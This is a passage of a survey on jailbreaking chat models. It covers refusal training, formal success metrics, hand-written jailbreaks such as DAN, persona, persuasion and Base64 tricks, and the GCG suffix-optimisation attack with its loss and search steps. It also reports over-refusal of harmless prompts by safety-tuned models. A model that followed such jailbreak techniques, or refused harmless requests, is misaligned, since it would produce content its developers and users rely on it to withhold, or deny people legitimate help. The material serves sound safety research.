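# From hand-written jailbreaks to optimised suffixes and attacks guided by hidden states

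## Refusal training and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a chat model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand in ordinary prose, usually putting the forbidden request inside a story or a role for the model to play. In 2023 researchers got automatic search to work. A program tries changes to a string placed after the request and keeps those that make the model more likely to answer. The resulting string often looks like gibberish. Later methods also use the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt.

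*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for building such attacks. One is to test a system against attackers it might actually face. The other is to learn how badly it can behave in the worst case, whether or not anyone would ever provoke that behaviour.

### Tokens, probabilities and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, written $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$. To produce a reply, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Refusals are generated the same way, when the opening words of a refusal are the likely continuation.

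Between the input and the probabilities lies a stack of blocks, often several dozen. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Each block then takes the vectors for the whole text and puts out new ones. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, write this as a chain:

$$H^{(0)}(X) = X, \qquad H^{(t+1)}(X) = F_t\big(H^{(t)}(X)\big)$$

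Here $X$ is the matrix of input vectors, one row per token, and $F_t$ is block number $t$. The rows of $H^{(t)}$ are the hidden states, one vector for each token at each layer, and the next-token probabilities depend on the last of them. Users of a chat website never see the hidden states, but someone running the model on their own hardware can record all of them. They can also compute the gradient, which is the rate at which any later value in the computation changes as the input vectors change.

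Chat products wrap the conversation in a template that uses special markers to separate the user's messages from the model's. In the usual setting, as Carlini and colleagues describe it, users control only the text of their own messages and can't edit the markers or the model's earlier replies.

### How a model learns to refuse

A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next token of web pages, which contain few examples of an assistant politely declining to help. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called this objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different task from following instructions helpfully and safely. Their fix at OpenAI, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became the template for the field.

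Researchers trained InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 (that is, continued its training) on roughly 13,000 prompts with these answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its answers scored higher with the reward model. Contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

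In most cases, InstructGPT models followed an instruction even when doing so could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues called this perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. The researchers wrote that the same techniques could train a model to refuse certain instructions, but they left this for future work.

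*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of a family of chat models whose weights it released, describes the later step. Annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, each combining a topic, such as theft or unqualified medical advice, with a manner of asking, such as a false premise or a role-play. They then wrote the safe answer the model should have given. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, Meta switched to comparisons, in which an annotator picked the safest of several responses, and used the choices to train a reward model for safety alone. Meta illustrates the effect with a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. An early version of the model wrote the email, but the final version declined and explained why.

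Meta also tested how the amount of safety data affected the model. It kept the helpfulness data at about 900,000 samples and trained six versions, using from none to all of about 100,000 safety samples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose, the worst responses became rarer, and the average helpfulness score remained stable, but the model also refused more harmless prompts. With all the safety data, it wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. It refused far more often on a set of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for the recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. Words like "bomb" could be enough to cause a refusal.

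Safety tuning has changed less than the models have. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still describes it as preference training on pairs of harmful and harmless responses, which teaches the model to refuse malicious instructions and comply with benign ones.

### What counts as a jailbreak

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak by its purpose: a user's direct attempt, through prompts, to get around restrictions on a model's output. To count successes, researchers need something more exact. Take a request $x$ that a model $M$ refuses. An attack is a transformation $T$ that turns $x$ into a new prompt $T(x)$ with the same intent, and it succeeds if

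$$J\big(M(T(x)),\, x\big) = 1,$$

where the judge $J$ returns 1 when the response fulfils the original request and 0 otherwise. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, and Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, both give definitions of this form.

The second argument of $J$ is the plain request $x$, rather than $T(x)$, because the transformation may have changed the wording so much that nobody could tell the intent from $T(x)$, as Xu and colleagues point out. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a looser version, in which the judge receives only the response and classifies it as objectionable or not. A response can be judged objectionable without answering what the attacker asked.

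In practice $J$ is a check for a set phrase, a person, a trained classifier or another language model, and these often disagree. No perfect judge exists. Boreiko and colleagues observe that having one would amount to solving the jailbreak problem, since a developer could run it on every response and block the bad ones.

The definition deliberately excludes retraining the model to remove its refusals, and Xu and colleagues also exclude writing the first words of the model's reply for it. Prompt injection is a separate problem because the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in an email or web page that an honest user's model will process, whereas in a jailbreak the attacker is the user.

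### Why training on examples gives no guarantee

Refusal training raises an average. Let $D$ be the distribution of prompts the developer trains on, and let $r(x, y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Leaving aside refinements, reinforcement learning pushes up

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim M(x)}\big[\, r(x, y)\,\big].$$

Suppose the model answers dangerously on prompts that make up one millionth of $D$. Fixing every one of them would raise this average by at most a millionth, so training exerts almost no pressure to fix them. It exerts no direct pressure on prompts outside $D$, where safety depends on how well the model generalises. An attacker doesn't draw prompts from $D$ and needs only one that the model answers dangerously. There are many candidates to try, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{135}$ different strings of 30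 tokens.

Boreiko and colleagues say that alignment provides "average-case safety". *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) more cautiously states that RLHF seems to improve average performance, that its effect on worst-case performance is unclear, and that it was not designed to withstand adversaries.

This matters because models often seem to learn something shallower than the rule behind the examples. Meta's trouble with the word "bomb" is one sign of this. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives another from OpenAI, whose reasoning model o3 fully answered one question on a dual-use subject but refused a second that asked for exactly the same information in more openly suspicious words. That is a single pair of prompts, chosen to illustrate a point. But *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*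 (2026) also argues that newer reasoning models trained in generic safe behaviour may rely on surface patterns in the input, which leaves them open to unfamiliar jailbreaks and makes them refuse harmless requests.

OpenAI has changed its training twice in response to problems of this kind. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes them partly to models having to infer the desired behaviour from labelled examples, so OpenAI trained its o-series models on the text of the safety rules and on reasoning about them before answering. With GPT-5 in 2025, it shifted the focus from the request to the response. The reward is now the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a careful partial answer can score higher than a refusal. Yuan and colleagues report safer behaviour on dual-use prompts and about the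 same safety on openly malicious ones. They tested on some 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT traffic, so these results too are mostly evidence about the average case.

There are theoretical reasons to expect exceptions to survive. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its formal framework, that if a model has any non-zero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompts will bring it out, with a probability that grows with the prompt's length. Training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it therefore does not rule out such prompts. Chen and colleagues make a more structural argument that small changes around a harmful input can make an aligned model answer instead of refusing, even while it still registers the input as harmful. The parts of the network that would have to cancel these changes also produce its ordinary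 helpful answers, so under the paper's assumptions safety trades off against usefulness.

Existence proofs like these show little about how hard the exceptions are to find, and in mid-2023 they were hard to find automatically. Carlini and colleagues showed that the best text attacks mostly failed against a model with alignment training. The attacks also failed on test cases built to have a known working input, so their earlier failures were weak evidence that the model was safe. By late 2025 attackers were doing much better. The International AI Safety Report (2025) notes that training against attacks had kept improving, but skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

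### White-box and black-box access

An attacker's search methods depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, and therefore its hidden states and gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and observe outputs. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) counts access as black-box whether the attacker sees only the text of the reply or also the token probabilities (usually given as logarithms). The difference matters in practice because probabilities can show that a change has made a refusal slightly less likely, even when the model still refuses. NIST adds a middle category, gray-box, for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

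Writing jailbreaks by hand requires only black-box access, as does using a second language model to write and revise prompts. Search that follows gradients needs white-box access. The main example is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the 2023 method that made suffix search reliable on aligned chat models. Other search methods can work without white-box access. Of the five automated attacks that Boreiko and colleagues compared, only GCG required access to the model's internals. Attacks guided by hidden states also need white-box access, because a chat interface does not expose hidden states.

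Attackers can still use white-box methods against closed models by building a prompt on a model with public weights and then trying it on the closed one. NIST warns that when such prompts transfer, open-weight models become a route to attacking closed ones.

### Attack success rate and perplexity

Two numbers recur in this literature. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test requests on which an attack succeeds. For $N$ requests $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

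$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} J\big(M(T(x_k)),\, x_k\big).$$

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the attack and the model. In the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues, GCG had an ASR of 0.70 on Vicuna-13b, an early open chat model, and 0.36 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The choice of judge and test requests also affects the ASR.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

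$$\text{PPL}(X) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of one in twenty, the text's perplexity would be 20, the same as if twenty tokens were equally likely at each step. Some defences block prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold, because a random jumble of tokens scores much higher than fluent text. The score depends on the model used, how it splits text into tokens, and how much context it gets. In Hugging Face's example, the large version of GPT-2 scores the same Wikipedia text at 19.44 when it is split into separate chunks and at 16.44 when the chunks overlap.

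*Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates attacks that people write by hand, without gradients or model internals, from attacks that a program finds by optimisation. Attacks guided by hidden states are also found by search, but the search uses a signal from inside the model.

| Kind of attack | Access it needs | Signal it uses | How its prompts look |
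|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | Black-box | The model's replies, as a person reads them | Ordinary prose, such as a role-play or a fictional frame |
| Found by search | White-box for gradient methods such as GCG; black-box for others, some of which need token probabilities | Gradients, token probabilities or a score for each reply | Often gibberish; some methods keep the text fluent |
| Guided by hidden states | White-box, on the target or on a stand-in model | Hidden states, for instance how they differ between refused and answered requests | Gibberish or fluent, depending on the method |

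## Jailbreaks written by hand

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users started looking for ways around its refusals almost at once. The best-known result was "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), a prompt that told ChatGPT to play an AI that had broken free of its rules. A 22-year-old college student who gave only the name Walker posted it on Reddit that December. Getahun reported in *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023) that Walker wrote it after about an hour and a half of testing, and thought ChatGPT's restrictions were also blocking content that probably didn't need blocking. The user who posted a later version did it for fun and for the chance to beat the other DAN posts.

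Within days some users found that the prompt no longer worked and suspected that OpenAI was closing the loophole, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). The company declined to comment on DAN, though its chief technology officer had told the Post that it was updating the model every week. Reddit users reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023 they had noticed that asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough, so DAN 5.0, the version that went viral, added a game in which ChatGPT lost points whenever it dropped the character.

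Fortune (2023) reported that by April 2023 the people writing jailbreaks included anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors. On the website Jailbreak Chat, users voted on which prompts worked best.

### Persona, fiction, persuasion and re-encoding

DAN is a persona prompt, which asks the model to play a character who wouldn't refuse. Some variants ask for two answers side by side, one from the ordinary assistant and one from a character who contradicts it. In others, the user claims to have switched on a special mode with fewer restrictions. Fiction prompts put the request inside a story or an imaginary world, where answering it looks like part of the narrative.

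Persuasion prompts give the model a reason to comply. Carlini and colleagues mention an early example in which users told ChatGPT they were researchers studying the harms of language models and needed samples of what a model should not say. Re-encoding changes the form of a request but keeps its meaning, for instance by translating it or writing it in a cipher. A person may be unable to read the result, so even in this period not every jailbreak was ordinary prose.

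Most successful prompts mix these types, and researchers have classified them in different ways. *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* (Zhou, Sun and Meng) cites a classification that sorts 78 jailbreaks into pretending, claiming higher privileges and shifting the model's attention.

### How well the shared prompts worked

The largest early collection comes from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, mostly identified by users' tags. As a check, three people labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

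Most of the writers were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 continued sharing them for more than 100 days. The most prolific account refined and posted 36 prompts over 250 days. Jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times as long as ordinary prompts, and got longer around the times OpenAI updated ChatGPT, but longer prompts didn't clearly work better. Many jailbreaks closely resembled harmless role-play prompts, which makes them hard to filter by meaning.

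To measure how often the jailbreaks worked, Shen and colleagues grouped them by similarity of wording and took five from each of the 11 largest groups. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy restricted, then put every question to six models five times with each of the 55 prompts, which gave 107,250 responses per model. The language model ChatGLM judged whether each response answered the question, and it matched human labels about 90% of the time on a sample of 400.

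On GPT-3.5, the average attack success rate was 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. But GPT-3.5 also answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. In two of the 13 categories, political lobbying and financial advice, it answered 97% and 80% of them, so a high success rate there is weak evidence that a jailbreak worked. The effect of jailbreaks is clearer in the categories that the model normally refused. For illegal activity, the rate rose from 5.3% without a jailbreak to 51.7% on average with one, and to 100% with the best prompt.

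The average prompt also had less effect on some other models. On Google's PaLM 2 it raised the rate only from 0.528 to 0.555, although the best prompt reached 0.910. Some prompts backfired. GPT-3.5 wrote campaign emails when asked plainly, but declined when a jailbreak was added to the same request, because the jailbreak had it play a character with no interest in email campaigns.

Five prompts scored above 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days. That figure measures how long the prompt had been in circulation. For how long prompts kept working, the better evidence is a test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5:

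| Version of GPT-3.5 (2023) | No jailbreak | Average of the 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| 13 June | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 |
| 6 November | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 |

The prompts worked about as well on the June version as on the March version, but most failed on the November version. This patching looks slower than what Reddit users had complained about the previous winter, perhaps because the sample included many later rewordings.

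The November version still answered as many plain questions as before, but with a jailbreak prompt attached it refused even to do a simple sum. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, which apparently reacted to the prompts more than to the questions. Automatic rewording easily got around it, bringing the best prompt's success rate back to 0.857. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten attempts to improve on the original prompt.

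### Two explanations for why they worked

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model to do several things at once. It has to predict text well, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Averaging the reward over training prompts, as in the formula for reinforcement learning given earlier, leaves out two terms that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. With them, the quantity that training pushes up is roughly

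$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(M \,\|\, M_0\big) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log M(z)\big].$$

Here $M_0$ is the model before this stage, and the KL term measures how far the probabilities of $M$ have drifted from those of $M_0$. In the last term, $z$ is text from the original pretraining data. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each term. So even safety training balances safety against keeping the model close to what it was. Wei and colleagues argue that a jailbreak can exploit this by making refusal score badly on the other terms. One of their attacks asks the model to open its reply with a phrase of enthusiastic agreement. The instruction is harmless in itself, so the model tends to follow it, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely comes after such an opening.

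Mismatched generalization arises because safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining. GPT-4 learned to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, from web text. Its safety training probably contained few harmful requests written that way, so it can understand such a request and carry it out but has never learned to refuse it.

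To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 jailbreak methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the two companies' safety testing, and labelled the results by hand. They counted a response as a success if it was on topic, whether or not it was accurate.

The most direct evidence for competing objectives comes from changing one part of an attack. GPT-4 answered about seven of the 32 requests with the enthusiastic opening and about two with a neutral greeting instead, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. A second attack, which included rules against the usual wording of a refusal, succeeded on eight requests. When the researchers reversed the rules to encourage apologies and caveats, it succeeded on none.

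The clearest evidence for mismatched generalization comes from comparing models. The Base64 attack worked on about a third of the requests for both GPT-4 and Claude. It almost never worked on the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 91% of the outcomes were unclear, apparently because the model couldn't read the encoding. Greater ability had made the other two models vulnerable to the attack. The best role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat, however, worked better on the weaker model, succeeding on 97% of requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% for GPT-4.

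On Claude v1.3 the same role-play prompt never worked. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role-play, and the training seems to have been too broad, since the model refused even a harmless question inside these role-plays. Some other kinds of attack still worked. Combinations of simple attacks succeeded on up to 84% of the 32 requests, and for every request at least one attack worked. On 317 further requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks, the best combination worked 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 89% on Claude.

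Wei and colleagues concluded from this that bigger models alone would not fix the problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't read Base64 won't catch a request written in it. They acknowledged that they could confirm their explanations only indirectly, because they could see neither the weights nor the training data of the models they tested. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls these explanations a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for the failures as insufficiently understood.

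### Persuasion and newer models

The tests on ChatGPT and Claude v1.3 are old. Newer models often reason before they answer, which might help them notice manipulation. In May 2026, a group mostly from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School published a large controlled experiment on this, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026).

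The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. In every conversation, they asked for help making one of six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, they wrote a prompt that used the principle and a control prompt that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000. A language model rated each response as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

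Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with persuasion. All 21 pairings of a model with a principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

| Principle | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (agreeing to a smaller request first) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (others do it too) | 57% | 76% |
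| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (time is running out) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (returning a favour) | 24% | 31% |

Meincke and colleagues warn that the differences between rows are weak evidence of which principle is strongest, because the effect depended heavily on how they worded each prompt. The commitment figure is especially hard to interpret because, in the published example, the persuasive version has an extra turn in which the model has already answered a related question, while the control is just the request. Some of the increase could come from the model continuing the pattern of its earlier answer, regardless of any effect of commitment.

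The researchers ran a pilot and kept only substances on which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the baseline of 35.3% also doesn't measure how often these models help with drug synthesis in general. This selection was sensible, since a prompt can't raise a rate of 100% and may not visibly move a rate of zero, but it means the experiment measures persuasion only where the models' responses already varied.

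Reasoning seems to have helped somewhat. In *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the group's preliminary study on GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance from about 33% to 72%. That study also used an easier request, to insult the user, so the two results aren't directly comparable. In the newer experiment, the models' reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was flattering them. Persuasion requires no gradients or technical skill. "People can jailbreak or bypass protections with basic persuasion techniques," Lennart Meincke told the university's news service in *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* (Penn Today, 2026).

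### Why researchers turned to automatic search

It isn't obvious why anyone needed a program to write jailbreaks when people could write them in an afternoon. The researchers who built the programs gave some of the reasons, and others can only be inferred from the circumstances.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, named two weaknesses of hand-written jailbreaks, which took a lot of human ingenuity and were brittle in practice. Writing a single jailbreak can be quick, however. DAN took its author an hour and a half. When a member of Zou's team had 30 seconds to reword each request on which their automatic attack had failed, nearly all of the requests then worked on GPT-3.5. Labour matters more to someone who wants to test a model thoroughly, over hundreds of requests and again after every update. One response was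 to automate the human style of writing, as in *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), which studied how 92 people with varied expertise created jailbreaks and used the results to build a prototype that generated such prompts automatically.

The evidence that hand-written jailbreaks are brittle is stronger. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tested, and Zou and colleagues observed that slightly better alignment training could often defeat the trick of asking a model to begin by agreeing. Developers could also read public prompts and patch their models against them. Zou and colleagues did not list patching as a motive for their work, but it is the most plausible reason for much of the brittleness. Some Discord users had already asked others not to repost their prompts where developers might see them.

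Carlini and colleagues were concerned that testing was patchy. Almost every method for checking that a model was harmless relied on test cases designed by people, which can show only that the model withstands what those people thought of. Anecdotes about jailbreaks were plentiful but hard to study scientifically. Carlini and colleagues said they wanted a reliable search method more to test whether defences worked than to create new attacks. Zou and colleagues made a related point about training. Developers had mostly taught models to resist people trying to trick them by hand, so a faster automatic attack might make much of that training insufficient.

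Open weights made the search practical. Vicuna, a chat model released in March 2023, was built on Meta's LLaMA and trained on about 70,000 user conversations with ChatGPT. Anyone could download it and compute its gradients, which was impossible with GPT-4 or Claude. Both Carlini and colleagues and Zou and colleagues used it, although neither group gave its release as a reason for their work. Wei and colleagues, who had access only to the closed models, left open whether having the weights would yield stronger jailbreaks.

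Even with gradients, automatic text search had a poor record. Carlini and colleagues tested two of the best existing methods, ARCA and GBDA, by using each to find up to 30 tokens that would make a model produce a toxic phrase. ARCA uses gradients to pick promising token swaps, while GBDA replaces the choice of tokens with probabilities that can be adjusted smoothly. When the tokens were placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on the old model GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna. GBDA succeeded 1% of the time on Vicuna.

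The attacks on Vicuna could have failed because the model was robust or because the search was weak. To test this, Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2 by brute force. They tried up to a million strings and chose as the target an output that had appeared only rarely, so every case had a solution. ARCA found one in 11% of cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. With the same increase, GBDA's success rate rose from 3% to about 10%. These results show that the search was weak, whether or not Vicuna was also robust.

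Work on images gave a much better reason to expect that jailbreaks could be found. Researchers had known for a decade that tiny, calculated changes to a picture could make an image classifier give almost any answer. Gradients work well on pixels because a program can repeatedly adjust each value slightly in the direction that helps. In text, the program has to swap one token for another, and the gradient predicts the effect of a swap poorly.

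Carlini and colleagues applied the image method to chat models that accept pictures, optimising the picture so that the reply would begin with a chosen harmful phrase. The attack worked every time on all four models they tested. Some of these models were built on Vicuna and converted the picture into vectors that the language model processed alongside the text vectors. Text attacks had mostly failed against Vicuna, but an attack succeeded once the attacker could adjust the model's input continuously.

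This proved that harmful input vectors existed, but not that any string of real tokens would have the same effect. Carlini and colleagues called the step from images to text a conjecture. Zou and colleagues took it up a month later, citing both the success with images and the failure with text. They explained the failure by pointing out that earlier work on text had mostly tried to fool classifiers, for instance into taking a hostile review for a friendly one. In that setting the altered text has to keep its meaning, because otherwise the new answer may be correct, and a changed answer on gibberish doesn't show a mistake. But a model should refuse a harmful request whatever nonsense is attached to it, so their method, GCG, could search for text without keeping it readable.

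## Suffixes found by search

GCG still had to build its gibberish suffixes from real tokens, and a gradient is a poor guide to which tokens to swap. GCG searches for a suffix that lowers the loss, a measure of how far the model is from producing the output the attacker wants. The gradient predicts how the loss changes when an input vector moves a very short distance, but another token's vector may be far away.

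An example with a single number in place of a vector shows the problem. Suppose the loss is $(v-1)^2$ and $v$ is currently 0, so the loss is 1 and its slope is −2. If $v$ is a pixel, the program can raise it to 0.1. The slope predicts a loss of 0.8, and the true value is 0.81. If $v$ stands for a token and the nearest alternative is at 3, the slope predicts that swapping to it will lower the loss by 6, but the swap raises the loss from 1 to 4.

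Chat models add another obstacle because their templates put markers between the user's message and the reply. ARCA was designed on the assumption that the attacker controls the text immediately before the reply, and Carlini and colleagues gave this as one reason it did much worse in their tests on chat models.

In September 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* described the discreteness of text as "only a temporary roadblock". Researchers had been working on ways around it since at least 2017.

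### HotFlip, universal triggers and AutoPrompt

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to guess which swap would do the most damage. If $v$ is the vector for the current character or word and $v'$ the vector for a possible replacement, the guess is

$$L(v') - L(v) \;\approx\; (v' - v)^{\top}\, \nabla_{v} L.$$

One gradient computation gives this estimate for every replacement at every position. Finding the true changes would require running the model once for each replacement.

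HotFlip attacked a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them by topic. Changing one letter of the word "mood" changed the classifier's label for a story about the centenary of Soweto from World to Sci/Tech. The attack made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of stories. It barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%. Swapping whole words was much harder because the new word had to preserve the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues could build only 41 such examples from a set of film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

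Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings that would work on any input. They used HotFlip's estimate but averaged the gradient over a batch of examples. One target model judged whether one sentence followed from another. On pairs where it did follow, adding a single word cut accuracy from about 90% to under 1%. Another string made GPT-2 produce racist text whatever the user had written. A string built on a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one.

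*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) had a harmless purpose. It tested what language models had learned by giving them sentences with a blank to fill in. Writing such sentences by hand was slow, and poor wording could make a model appear to have learned less than it had. The program used the gradient to shortlist replacements for one position, then ran the model on each and kept the best. On a test of whether film reviews were positive or negative, the prompt it found gave the model RoBERTa an accuracy of 91.4%, against 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote in ordinary English. The winning prompt, found three years before GCG, put the gibberish "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank.

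### What GCG optimises

Zou and colleagues describe GCG as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. They gave the search a new goal, taken partly from hand-written jailbreaks, of making the model begin its reply by agreeing. GCG searches for a suffix that makes this opening probable, whereas a person writing a prompt can only ask for it.

Let $x$ be the request, $s$ the suffix and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ the tokens of the wanted opening. Leaving out the template's markers, the loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

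$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\big(y_i \mid x, s, y_{<i}\big)$$

Suppose the opening has three tokens, and the model at first gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8, each computed as if the tokens before it had already appeared. The loss is $4.6 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 5.5$, and the chance of getting the whole opening is 0.4%. If a better suffix raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.67 and the chance rises to 51%. Most of the improvement comes from the first token, where the model had initially put 99% of the probability on other tokens.

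Zou and colleagues chose a target opening that agrees to the request and restates it, such as "Sure, here is a recipe for bread" for a harmless request. They considered targeting a complete harmful answer, but a request has many acceptable answers and the model may be more likely to produce a different one. A full answer would also tie the suffix to a single request. Targeting only the first word of agreement would not be specific enough, because a suffix could achieve it with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke.

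A fixed opening also takes little compute to test. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that one pass through the model gives the probability of every token in a known opening, whereas judging a whole reply would require the program to generate it token by token. They also found that a model that had begun with harmful output went on producing it without further help from the attacker.

Later work suggests why the opening of the reply matters so much. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared aligned models with their base models and found that safety training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of the reply. Making an unaligned model more likely to open with a simple refusal brought its safety close to that of an aligned one. If refusal training works mostly through those first tokens, a suffix that changes them removes most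 of the protection. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes GCG as an attack aimed directly at the first few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the alignment of current models as shallow in this sense.

### How the search works

Testing every possible single-token swap in the suffix would take too much computation, because each test means running the model and each position has tens of thousands of possible tokens. GCG instead uses the gradient to shortlist promising tokens for each position. It then computes the exact loss for a random sample of swaps from the shortlists, keeps the best one and repeats the process from the new suffix. To find a suffix that works for many requests, it combines the losses from a set of training requests.

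AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG tests replacements across all positions in the same step. Zou and colleagues called this a seemingly minor change and were surprised by how much it helped, since both methods ran the model the same number of times.

The exact evaluation is essential because the gradient is nearly useless for ranking the shortlisted tokens. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the gradient's ranking with the true changes in loss and found an agreement of 0.044, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The paper attributes the error to distance, because the gradient's estimate gets less accurate the further a replacement's vector lies from the current one, as in the example with $v$ above. The gradient may still be useful for choosing the shortlist, since the figure covers only tokens already on it.

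### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests, to test their attack. In the string test, an attack counted as a success only if the model output the exact string. In the request tests, it counted if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, which a human sometimes had to judge. The last row of the table gives the results for a single suffix that the researchers optimised on 25 requests and tried on 100 others.

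| Test | Vicuna-7B: GCG | Vicuna-7B: AutoPrompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat: GCG | Llama-2-7B-Chat: AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
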